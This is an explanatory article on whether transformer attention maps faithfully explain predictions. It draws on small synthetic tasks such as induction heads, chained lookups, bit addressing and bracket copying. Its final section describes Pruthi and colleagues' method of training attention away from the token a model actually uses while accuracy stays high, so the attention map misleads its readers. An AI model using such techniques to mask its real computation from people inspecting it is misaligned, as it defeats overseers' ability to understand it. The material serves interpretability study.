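# When attention weights do not explain a transformer: evidence from small language tasks

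## What attention weights are, and when they would explain an answer

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences, and most current language models are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation is attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. The attention weights are the share drawn from each position, and the network computes them afresh for every input. They are easy to extract and draw as a heatmap, which people often read as an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether that reading is correct depends on the arithmetic inside the network, and it can be checked on small tasks with a known correct algorithm.

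### Inside one layer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In small artificial tasks, a token is usually one letter, digit or bracket. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and most designs add information about the token's position. The usual kind of language model predicts the next token at each position.

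From then on, every position has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, a final matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's best guess. A token's own embedding can therefore reach the final scores without passing through any attention head, and an attention map does not show this direct path. Elhage and colleagues note that the path helps the model predict fixed pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

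An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position $i$, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream vector $x_i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value, and training sets the numbers in the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

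$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, which would slow down training. The exponentials and the division by their sum form the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The sum runs only over positions $l$ up to $i$, because a model that predicts the next token must not use the tokens that follow. The attention map is the table of all $A_{ij}$ for one head on one input.

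The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output and $W_O$ is one more learned matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this computation are separable. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle which positions the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries over from them. An attention map displays only the results of the first half.

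If all scores in a row are equal, the head has uniform attention. Each of the $i$ visible tokens gets the weight $1/i$, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors, passed through $W_O$. This average can carry useful information, such as the share of tokens that are opening brackets, even though the attention map looks empty. Many models also place a start token before the input, which has no content of its own but can still receive attention.

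After attention comes the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position (written as a row), $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned vectors, and the maximum replaces every negative number by zero. A feed-forward layer cannot move information between positions, but it can transform whatever the heads have delivered, and it can store facts about single tokens. According to Elhage and colleagues, these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Nothing that happens in them appears in the attention map of the same layer. (Real models also rescale their vectors at several points, a step that these formulas leave out.)

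### An example with two tokens

Take the input "the cats" and one head at the position of "cats", which can attend to both words. Suppose the scaled scores are 2.2 for "the" and 0 for "cats". The exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. On a heatmap, "the" would be dark and "cats" nearly white.

Now suppose that the value vector of "the" is (0.1, 0) and that of "cats" is (0, 5), and that $W_O$ changes nothing. The head adds up

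$$0.9 \times (0.1,\, 0) + 0.1 \times (0,\, 5) = (0.09,\, 0) + (0,\, 0.5) = (0.09,\, 0.5)$$

The other word has a ninth of the weight of "the" but contributes more than five times as much to the output. Setting the contribution of "the" to zero leaves (0, 0.5), which is almost the same as the original output.

Deleting "the" from the input is a different intervention. The softmax would then give "cats" the full weight of 1, and the output would be (0, 5), ten times what "cats" contributed before. So the weight on "the" does affect the output, by keeping the contribution of "cats" small. But a reader who took the dark square to mean that the head gathers information from "the" would still be wrong.

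Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this situation in BERT, a widely used language model. Its separator token received very large weights, but the vectors that the heads took from it were short. They therefore measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Length can also mislead. If a later layer uses only the first of the two numbers in the example, then "the" is the word that affects the answer after all.

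### Why the maps looked like explanations

An attention map is a table with the same tokens along both sides, so a reader can pick a word and see which other words received weight from it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) attributes part of the appeal of these maps to their resemblance to human reading patterns. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and results from BERT seemed to support this. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's 144 heads, treating the word with the largest weight as each head's prediction of a grammatical relation. One head's prediction was the right noun for 94.3% of determiners (words such as "the"), compared with 51.7% for the best fixed-position rule, such as "always take the next word". Another head linked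 direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for such a rule. BERT had learned this without any grammatical labels. Over all relations, however, the best single head reached only 34.5%, against a baseline of 26.3%, and *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of the field, likewise reports that no single head holds the complete syntactic tree. All these percentages measure agreement between a map and a linguist's annotation. They don't show whether BERT's predictions depended on the weights, a question researchers began to dispute in 2019.

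### Three claims that a reader may make from a map

Imagine a model that receives the sequence "a 3 b 7 c 5 b" and has to give the digit that followed the earlier "b". It answers 7, and at the last position one head places a weight of 0.95 on the 7. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- The head took its information from the position of the 7.
- The 7 decided the answer, so a 4 in its place would have led to the answer 4.
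- The model runs a lookup algorithm: it finds the earlier copy of the last letter and copies the token after it, for any letters in any order.

The map is close to direct evidence of where the head took its information, provided the value vector is not negligible, as in the example with "the cats". But a position is not the same as a token. After the first layer, the vector at the position of the 7 may contain information from the "b" next to it. Elhage and colleagues find that the naive reading holds for heads that act in isolation, but can go wrong when the output of one head feeds into the queries, keys or values of another. This cannot happen with a single attention layer, which is one reason to begin with very small models.

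The attention map alone is not enough to show that a token decided the answer. If "b" always came with 7 in the training data, a feed-forward layer could have stored that pair, and the model would then answer 7 regardless of what the head delivered. The attention map could look the same in either case. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, which here means replacing the 7 with a 4 and checking whether the answer becomes 4.

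A claim about the algorithm also covers untried inputs, so an account of attention can fit every familiar input and still be wrong about the algorithm. If "b 7" was always the second pair in training, a head that gives its weight to the fourth position regardless of the letters would produce the same map as a head that matches letters. Changing the order of the pairs would distinguish the two. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a real case of this. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets and then simplified the second layer's queries and keys, as researchers often do to make attention understandable. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training set. On new structures, the original was still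 almost always right, but the simplified model deviated considerably from it.

### What makes an explanation faithful

A correct explanation in this sense is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For a network, a faithful explanation describes what the model computed. Human approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because people can find an explanation convincing or useful even if it is unrelated to that computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model when it was right, but the heatmaps would have nothing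 to do with how the model reached its predictions.

A heatmap can be tested as a claim about which tokens are relevant to the answer. If the claim is right, erasing the tokens with the highest weights should change the answer, and erasing those with the lowest should not. But interventions can also mislead. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing only one has little effect, even though the model depends on the pair.

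Two models with the same predictions may compute them differently, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list. This casts doubt on a more indirect argument that Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, and that much of the literature relies on. The argument assumes that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so different heatmaps for the two would discredit the heatmaps. When two equally accurate transformers have different attention maps, it takes an intervention to tell whether the maps are poor guides to the computation or the models compute the answer differently. Jacovi and Goldberg further argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may hold for some tasks and inputs but not others, which is a reason to examine attention task by task.

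### Why small artificial tasks make good tests, and what they cost

In ordinary text, several words usually suggest the same continuation, and we don't know beforehand which of them a model needs. A synthetic task removes this difficulty. One example is a Dyck language, the set of correctly nested strings of brackets, which includes "[()]" but not "([)]". After "[(" the only closing bracket allowed is ")", because the most recent bracket still open is "(". The experimenter knows which token ought to decide the answer, can replace it, and knows what the new answer should be. At least one correct algorithm is also known, which is to keep a stack of open brackets and remove the top one when its matching bracket arrives. A trained model may have found a different algorithm, and this is one of the things the tests examine.

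Small models also take so little compute to train that researchers can compare many of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, chose Dyck languages because their possible solutions are easier to characterize than those for natural language, and compared 40 random initializations of each architecture they measured. A single model could not show whether a striking attention map came from the task or from the random starting weights. Artificial data also makes it possible to separate training and test material cleanly. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses artificial data for this reason, because the experimenter has to control which words and sentence structures appear in each set. Friedman and colleagues could hold back whole bracket structures and nesting depths from training in the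 same way.

Results from models with one or two layers may not carry over to large ones. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no feed-forward components, whereas GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with both attention and feed-forward components. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a study of two-layer models, warns against extrapolating its results directly to large language models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compared pretrained language models with small transformers trained from scratch and found that each group succeeded on tasks that the other failed.

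Some findings from small models also hold in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues report that large models contain many heads of a type they first worked out in two-layer models, and Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in larger models trained on computer code. A single small transformer in which a heavily weighted token has no effect on the answer is enough to refute the rule that heavy attention always marks an important token, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in large models. A small transformer with a readable and correct attention map is even weaker evidence about large ones, because a network with dozens of layers has many more routes by which information can reach the answer.

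## Looking up an earlier item: when the attention map shows the lookup

In a lookup task, a model has to find one earlier item in its input and return it. Attention suits this task because a head can give almost all its weight to one position and copy the content there. This makes lookup a favourable case for inferring a model's mechanism from its attention map, and in several experiments the inferred mechanism was largely right.

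### Continuing a repeated string

After the string ABCDEFABC, the next letter should be D, because D followed C the first time. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers learn a general method for such repetitions. They named the head that completes it an induction head. The method works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" gives most of its weight, at every position, to the position just before. At the first D, it adds information about C to the residual stream.
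2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated vectors, so the key at the first D contains information about C.
3. At the last position, the current letter is C. The query there matches the key at the first D, and the induction head gives that position most of its weight.
4. The value vector carries the letter D to the last position and raises the score of D as the next token.

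Once D stands at the end of the string, the same steps produce E, and then F.

A one-layer model can't do this lookup. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain that a head in such a model computes each attention score only from the two tokens involved. The embedding of the first D contains nothing about the C before it, so no key at that position can match C. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models copy more crudely. The heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training text, regardless of what followed it in the present input, and make the model more likely to predict those tokens. By the researchers' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying.

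These one-layer heads make a typical error that their attention maps don't show. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". The map shows weight on "keep" in all four cases and doesn't distinguish the good continuations from the bad ones.

In a two-layer model, the induction head's map on a repeated string shows a line parallel to the diagonal. For each letter in the second copy, the weight falls on the letter just after its match in the first copy. If a letter has not occurred before, its weight falls on the start token, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore scaled the weights in many of their maps by the length of the value vectors, much as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT.

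The line alone does not show how the head finds the earlier item. In ABCDEFABC, a head that always attended five positions back would also attend to D from the final C. Ordinary text helps rule this out because its repetitions come at irregular distances, and the induction heads followed repeated names such as "Dursley" through the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Elhage and colleagues also tested a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which tokens usually follow each other could not help there.

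Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models and measured the effect on in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its beginning. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of this ability appeared to come from the induction heads. Removing a head shows that the finished model depends on it but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, doesn't show that the ability arose because the head formed.

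A change to the architecture provides evidence on that second point. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $s$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The mixture supplies the information that otherwise has to come from the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

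### How much of an induction head the maps reveal

A more detailed test, the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, gave a less clear-cut result. The model had two layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. The researchers chose two induction heads and one previous-token head by looking at the attention maps. They replaced the induction heads' output with what the same heads produced on an unrelated text. On tokens where induction is especially useful, this raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads did matter.

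Next, the researchers restored only the information involved in the four steps. The keys received the previous token through the previous-token head, while the queries and values received only the embedding of the token at their own position. This recovered only 35% of the difference, although the loss should have returned to 0.160 if the four steps were the whole mechanism. When the researchers restricted only one of the three inputs at a time, the recovery was 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries.

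So the usual account described what the heads copied better than how they found the position. Recovery rose to 76% when the researchers included the average effect of the other first-layer heads and let queries and keys use the last three tokens. It reached 86% to 91% when they also accounted for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. The induction heads in this model apparently matched more than a single token, which their own attention maps did not show.

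### Chains of lookups

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) extends the task to several lookups in a row and calls it the retrieval problem. Suppose the input contains the pairs "cd", "bc" and "ab", in that order and among other material, and ends with "a". The model has to take three steps, from a to b, from b to c and from c to d, and answer "d". The induction task is the same problem with only one step. A version in ordinary language is "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob. Where does Charlie live?"

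One might expect each step to need its own layer. But all positions work in parallel, so the middle of the chain can join up while the last position is still finding its first match. Muşat calculated how fast this can go under two simplifying assumptions:

- A position can attend to another only if the two already share a piece of information, such as the same token or the same place in the input.
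- A position that attends to another takes over all the information there.

Now line up the relevant positions in the order of the chain: the final "a", the "a" of "ab", the "b" of "ab", the "b" of "bc" and so on. Each position starts with two pieces of information, its token and the location of its pair, and shares one of them with each neighbour in the line. In every layer, a position can join its own stretch of the chain to the stretches on either side. The length of a stretch therefore grows by a factor of about three per layer, and after $t$ layers it is at most $3^t + 1$ pieces. A chain of $n$ steps has $2n + 1$ pieces between the final query and the answer. The last position can reach the answer only if $3^t + 1 \ge 2n + 1$, which gives

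$$t \ge \log_3(2n)$$

The minimum is two layers for 4 steps, three for 13 and four for 40. The input length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the required depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The formula gives only a lower bound, which is loose for short chains. For one step it gives 0.63, which would allow a single layer, but an induction head needs two.

Other theoretical work supports a logarithmic relationship between the number of steps and the number of layers needed. For a closely related task with $n$ steps, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) constructs a transformer with one head per layer and $\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 2$ layers, so it uses two layers for a single step. The paper's matching lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture. Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for adding layers. *The Head Complexity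 of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $n$ heads cannot solve chains of $n + 1$ steps.

### Reading the chain from the maps

In his experiments, Muşat put four chains into every input and gave each symbol a new random vector of four numbers each time, so a feed-forward layer could not store which symbol follows which. The model had to produce the vectors at the end of the lookups, and Muşat scored it by mean squared error. Always answering with zeros would give an error of about 1.

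Muşat first trained transformers with one to eight layers, eight models at each depth, for 10,000 training steps. Each layer had eight heads, and the residual stream had 128 dimensions. When the training target was only the last symbol of each chain, every model failed, even on chains of three steps. The models made progress only when the target also included the intermediate symbols, which he calls an implicit curriculum. Symbols further along the chain were harder to learn and needed more layers.

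To find the mechanism, Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and a single head per layer, on chains of three steps. All three reached an error below 0.01. He plotted the attention maps for different inputs and wrote down which positions each head seemed to connect. He tested this reading by overwriting the attention weights. He gave heads that appeared idle either uniform attention or weights that made every position attend only to itself. For a head that appeared to matter, he built a map by hand, with a weight of 1 on the expected position and 0 everywhere else.

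With all these replacements made at once, the error stayed below 0.05. Disabling one more of the connections that seemed useful usually raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89. But disabling the first useful head in each model, which linked the two symbols of a pair as a previous-token head does, left the error between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat concludes that this head serves mainly to enable the later ones. That fits the design of the test, since the hand-built maps already set where the later heads attended and made their keys irrelevant.

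This is strong evidence that the maps showed the route of the information. It is weaker evidence of how the queries and keys produced that route, a point on which the standard account of induction heads also proved incomplete. Beyond the first useful head, the three models had learned very different circuits, so a map could explain one model without explaining another. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough. The experiment swapped pairs only with pairs from the same step of other chains, so it does not show whether the circuits would work if the steps came in a different order.

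### The order in which the heads appear

Muşat trained another model to see how such a circuit develops. It had 24 layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It learned chains of four steps, from A through B, C and D to E. He saved a copy of the model every 80 training steps and measured the average weight on each connection of the final circuit.

Learning was slow for the first 450 of the 800 passes through the training data. Then an induction head formed abruptly from the heads in layers 14 and 21, and the model could retrieve B. Soon afterwards, the head in layer 22 began to reuse this result to retrieve C. The head in layer 23 followed with D, and the one in layer 24, much later, with E. In every run of the earlier experiment with intermediate targets, the error had fallen in the same order, first for the first symbol, then for the second,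 and so on.

Induction heads also appear suddenly in language models. Olsson and colleagues saw them form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a minimal version of the task, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length.

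### Looking up a bit by its address

An experiment published on the queelius blog in June 2026 shows how the lookup can stop being visible in the attention map. The first of two posts, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, describes the task. The model receives a string of memory bits followed by an address, and must output the bit stored there. With the memory 01101001 and the address 101 (binary for 5), the answer is 0, the bit in cell 5 counting from zero.

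A one-layer model fails here for much the same reason as in the induction task. The query at the last position depends only on the token there, while the rest of the address is at other positions. In a two-layer model with a small memory, the first layer gathered the address bits in one place. In the second layer, the relevant head gave almost all its weight to the addressed cell, so the attention map showed the lookup.

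With a larger memory, the two-layer model stayed only slightly better than chance. Making it wider or training it longer did not help, but a three-layer model with the same width and amount of training solved the task. The posts don't give widths or memory sizes, so it is unclear how large the memory has to be before two layers are no longer enough.

The second post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, examines the deeper model. For most addresses, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell. Yet when the author flipped only the addressed bit in memory, the output followed it about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other single bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time. Both measurements are necessary because a model that output whether the number of ones was odd would also respond to every flip of the addressed bit, but it would respond to flips of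 all the other bits too.

To trace the bit's route, the author ran the model once on the original memory and once with the addressed bit flipped. He then copied residual stream vectors from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time, and noted where this restored the original answer. The bit moved from its cell towards the last position over several layers, so a head in a late layer could read it from a position other than the addressed cell. The value vectors may also have offset the weights, as in the example with "the cats", but the posts include no measurements of the vectors' size.

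He settled on a looser account, in which the extra layers assemble the query in several stages and the lookup is spread over heads and layers. His two initial explanations were that a particular layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves, but the data contradicted both.

This is one author's informal experiment, and he describes the accompanying book, *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, as teaching material, not new research. The flip test is simple enough to be convincing about this model, but the posts do not show how often other training runs would produce equally unreadable maps.

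### Which claims the maps supported

The experiments differ in how far the maps supported each of the three claims that a reader may make from them:

| Experiment | Source of the information | Deciding token | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated string, two layers | Supported | Supported, with random tokens as a check | Correct in outline, but incomplete about queries and keys |
| Retrieval problem | Supported; hand-built maps kept the error low | Supported; fresh symbols excluded stored pairs | Supported for each model separately, with the steps in a fixed order |
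| Small memory, two layers | Supported | Supported by the map together with correct answers | Two stages visible, but no intervention reported |
| Larger memory, three layers | Not supported | Not supported; the flip test identified the bit | Not supported; copying vectors between runs showed only the route |

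## Copying and reversing strings: attention the answer does not depend on

In the lookup tasks, the model had to return an item from elsewhere in the input, so some head had to move it to the output position. Copying a string position by position does not require this. If the input is "[()]", the correct output at each position is the bracket already there. The heads still produce attention maps, and some of these maps look as if they follow a rule.

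### Copying brackets

Wen and colleagues mainly studied the prediction of closing brackets, but in a side experiment they trained transformers to copy strings from a Dyck language with two types of brackets. One four-layer model reached a validation accuracy above 96%, and several of its attention maps looked easy to interpret. In the second layer, attention fell on closing brackets of one type and opening brackets of the other. In the third layer it fell on closing brackets, and in the fourth it fell on tokens other than the closing brackets of one type. A one-layer model reached a validation accuracy above 90%, and its attention seemed to fall only on closing brackets.

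None of these patterns helps with copying. To output "(" at the third position, a model needs access to the third token there, and the location of the closing brackets doesn't provide it. Wen and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to paths that bypass attention, such as the residual stream.

In the copying task, the residual stream vector $x_i$ initially contains the embedding of the token that the model has to output at position $i$. Suppose that $W_V$ is zero, so the heads add nothing to $x_i$, and that the feed-forward layers add nothing either. Then $x_i$ reaches the final matrix unchanged, and this matrix only has to map each embedding back to its token. Such a model copies every string perfectly for any choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so its heads could have any attention map. Copying can also remain perfect when the heads add something to the residual stream, as long as the final matrix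 still maps the result to the correct token.

This explanation is most convincing for the one-layer model, where every vector that the head mixes comes from a single token. At an opening bracket, a head that attends only to closing brackets receives no value vector from the bracket that the model has to copy. The query depends on that bracket, so the head could in principle pass on some information by distributing its weight differently for different brackets, but the residual stream is a much simpler route. In the four-layer model, the vector at a closing bracket may already contain information about other tokens by the time a later head attends to it.

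Wen and colleagues report no intervention that tests the explanation. Ablation could test it. Kadem and Zheng describe two forms of ablation, which replace a head's output either with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is less likely to give the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. If ablating all the heads of a bracket-copying model left its accuracy unchanged, the answer would have to come through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.

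In another four-layer model with an accuracy above 96%, some heads attended to closing brackets, while others attended to the current position. Wen and colleagues note that attention to the current position solves the copying task. But this pattern doesn't show that the head did the copying, because the residual stream also carries the token to that position, so removing the head might change nothing. In this task, an attention map alone is not enough to establish which route the model used, whether or not the map seems to fit the correct algorithm.

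The paper also proves, as Proposition 1, that for any query and key matrices, some output weights make the transformer's output zero on every input. The proof sets the final matrix and its added constants to zero. This result shows little by itself, because a model that gives every token the same score cannot copy or do anything else. The same argument would also make the embeddings and the feed-forward layers irrelevant, since a final matrix of zeros cuts off everything before it. A result about models that solve the task would be more informative. The construction with $W_V = 0$ is a simple example for copying, and Wen and colleagues prove much stronger results for closing brackets. Such constructions show which attention maps a correct model can have, but experiments are needed to show which ones training produces.

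### Other weights, same prediction

Researchers had been arguing since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions, mostly with experiments on recurrent networks. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or a GRU, processes a text one token at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each token. A bidirectional network also processes the text backward and joins the two hidden states at each position. In the models under dispute, one attention layer averaged these joined states, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction.

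Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs of this kind to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave effectively the same score, 0.01 on a scale where 1 means positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

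To find such alternatives, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets that put weight on none of the same tokens. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum difference.

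The arithmetic of a two-way classifier helps explain why. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\theta$ the vector of output weights, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Each word thus contributes a single number $s_t$, and any weights that give the same average of these numbers give the same prediction. The film reviews in the experiment had an average length of 179 tokens. For a review of that length, there are 179 weights and only two equations to satisfy: the weights must add up to 1, and the average must stay the same. The weights must also not be negative, but this still leaves a great deal of freedom.

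Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and the other was how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. For the bidirectional LSTMs, the attention and gradient rankings agreed modestly, with average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, they were between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the lower agreement, because its hidden state at one word can contain information from all the others. They did not regard the gradient ranking as the truth about importance, so a low correlation alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

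There were exceptions. In a task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records, a few words were strong signs of the disease. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere changed the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In some of their models, attention combined the sentences of a text, often ten or fewer. Even in these models, erasing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. Serrano and Smith nevertheless considered the results for single weights tentatively positive. The test is hard to interpret because a film review usually contains several sentences that express the same opinion, so the decision can stay the same when the most important one is erased.

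### The demand for a trained alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had not found an alternative model. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, whereas the original weights came from a component trained together with the rest of the network. No trained network had produced the new weights, and perhaps no single one could produce them for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide an explanation without being the only one, so a second explanation would not make the first false.

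Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained versions with uniform attention and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. On two datasets of news texts, the score fell by less than 0.01. Other weights can be expected to leave such a model's predictions unchanged, and they dropped both datasets from their later tests. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

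They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. For each text, the quantity to minimize was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ stands for the new model and $b$ for the original. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The same network had to work for every text.

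Such models did exist. On film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.405. On the diabetes task, a model with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original score of 0.775. Larger differences could reduce performance, and at a divergence of 0.646 the diabetes score fell to 0.690. Jain and Wallace's method had therefore exaggerated how freely attention can vary, but their basic claim survived in a weaker form. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should make anyone looking for the one true, faithful interpretation in the weights more cautious.

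They also found evidence in favour of attention by using the trained models' weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to have different attention. The original weights had evidently marked informative words. However, weights can be faithful to the original model and still do badly on this test. Suppose that a recurrent network attends to the word just after the informative one, because the hidden state there contains what it needs. Its weights would be a poor guide for the simpler network, which sees each word in isolation, but they would correctly show which hidden state the recurrent network used.

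*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's method for training an alternative model to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method did not produce different attention weights on these tasks, so the results on two-way classification can't be assumed to hold for all tasks, although the failure of one method doesn't prove that no alternative model exists.

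### Training attention away from the right token

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the ambiguity of film reviews with three string tasks:

- In bigram flipping, the model swaps the tokens within each pair, so "a b c d" becomes "b a d c".
- In copying, it outputs the input unchanged.
- In reversal, it outputs the input backwards.

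The inputs were random sequences of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with 100,000 sequences for training and another 100,000 for the final test. Because the tokens are random, a token's neighbours don't help predict it, and a guess would be right about once in a thousand times. A model that does well on new sequences must therefore be using the token itself, even if its attention map shows no weight there.

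All three tasks used the same architecture, a recurrent network with attention rather than a transformer. A bidirectional GRU encoder read the input, and a GRU decoder then generated the output one token at a time, attending to the encoder's hidden states at each step. Unlike the bracket-copying transformers, the decoder does not start with the right token at each output position, so it has to get the token from the encoder somehow.

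Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \boldsymbol{\alpha}^T \mathbf{m})$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ contains the attention weights, and $\mathbf{m}$ has a 1 for every forbidden token and a 0 for every other token. Their product $\boldsymbol{\alpha}^T \mathbf{m}$ is the total weight on forbidden tokens, which the paper calls the attention mass. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 3.0 for an attention mass of 0.95, 0.69 for a mass of 0.5, and 0.05 for a mass of 0.05. In the string tasks, the forbidden token was always the one that the decoder had to output next, so the penalty pushed attention away from the token where a reader of the attention map would expect it.

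The accuracies below are percentages of correct output tokens, with the percentage of attention on the correct input token in brackets. All values are averages over five runs.

| Attention | Bigram flipping | Copying | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 (94.5) | 99.9 (98.8) | 100.0 (94.1) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 99.9 (24.4) | 100.0 (27.3) | 100 (27.6) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 99.8 (0.03) | 92.9 (0.02) | 99.8 (0.01) |
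| Uniform attention | 97.8 (5.2) | 93.8 (5.2) | 88.1 (4.7) |
| No attention | 96.4 (0) | 84.1 (0) | 84.1 (0) |

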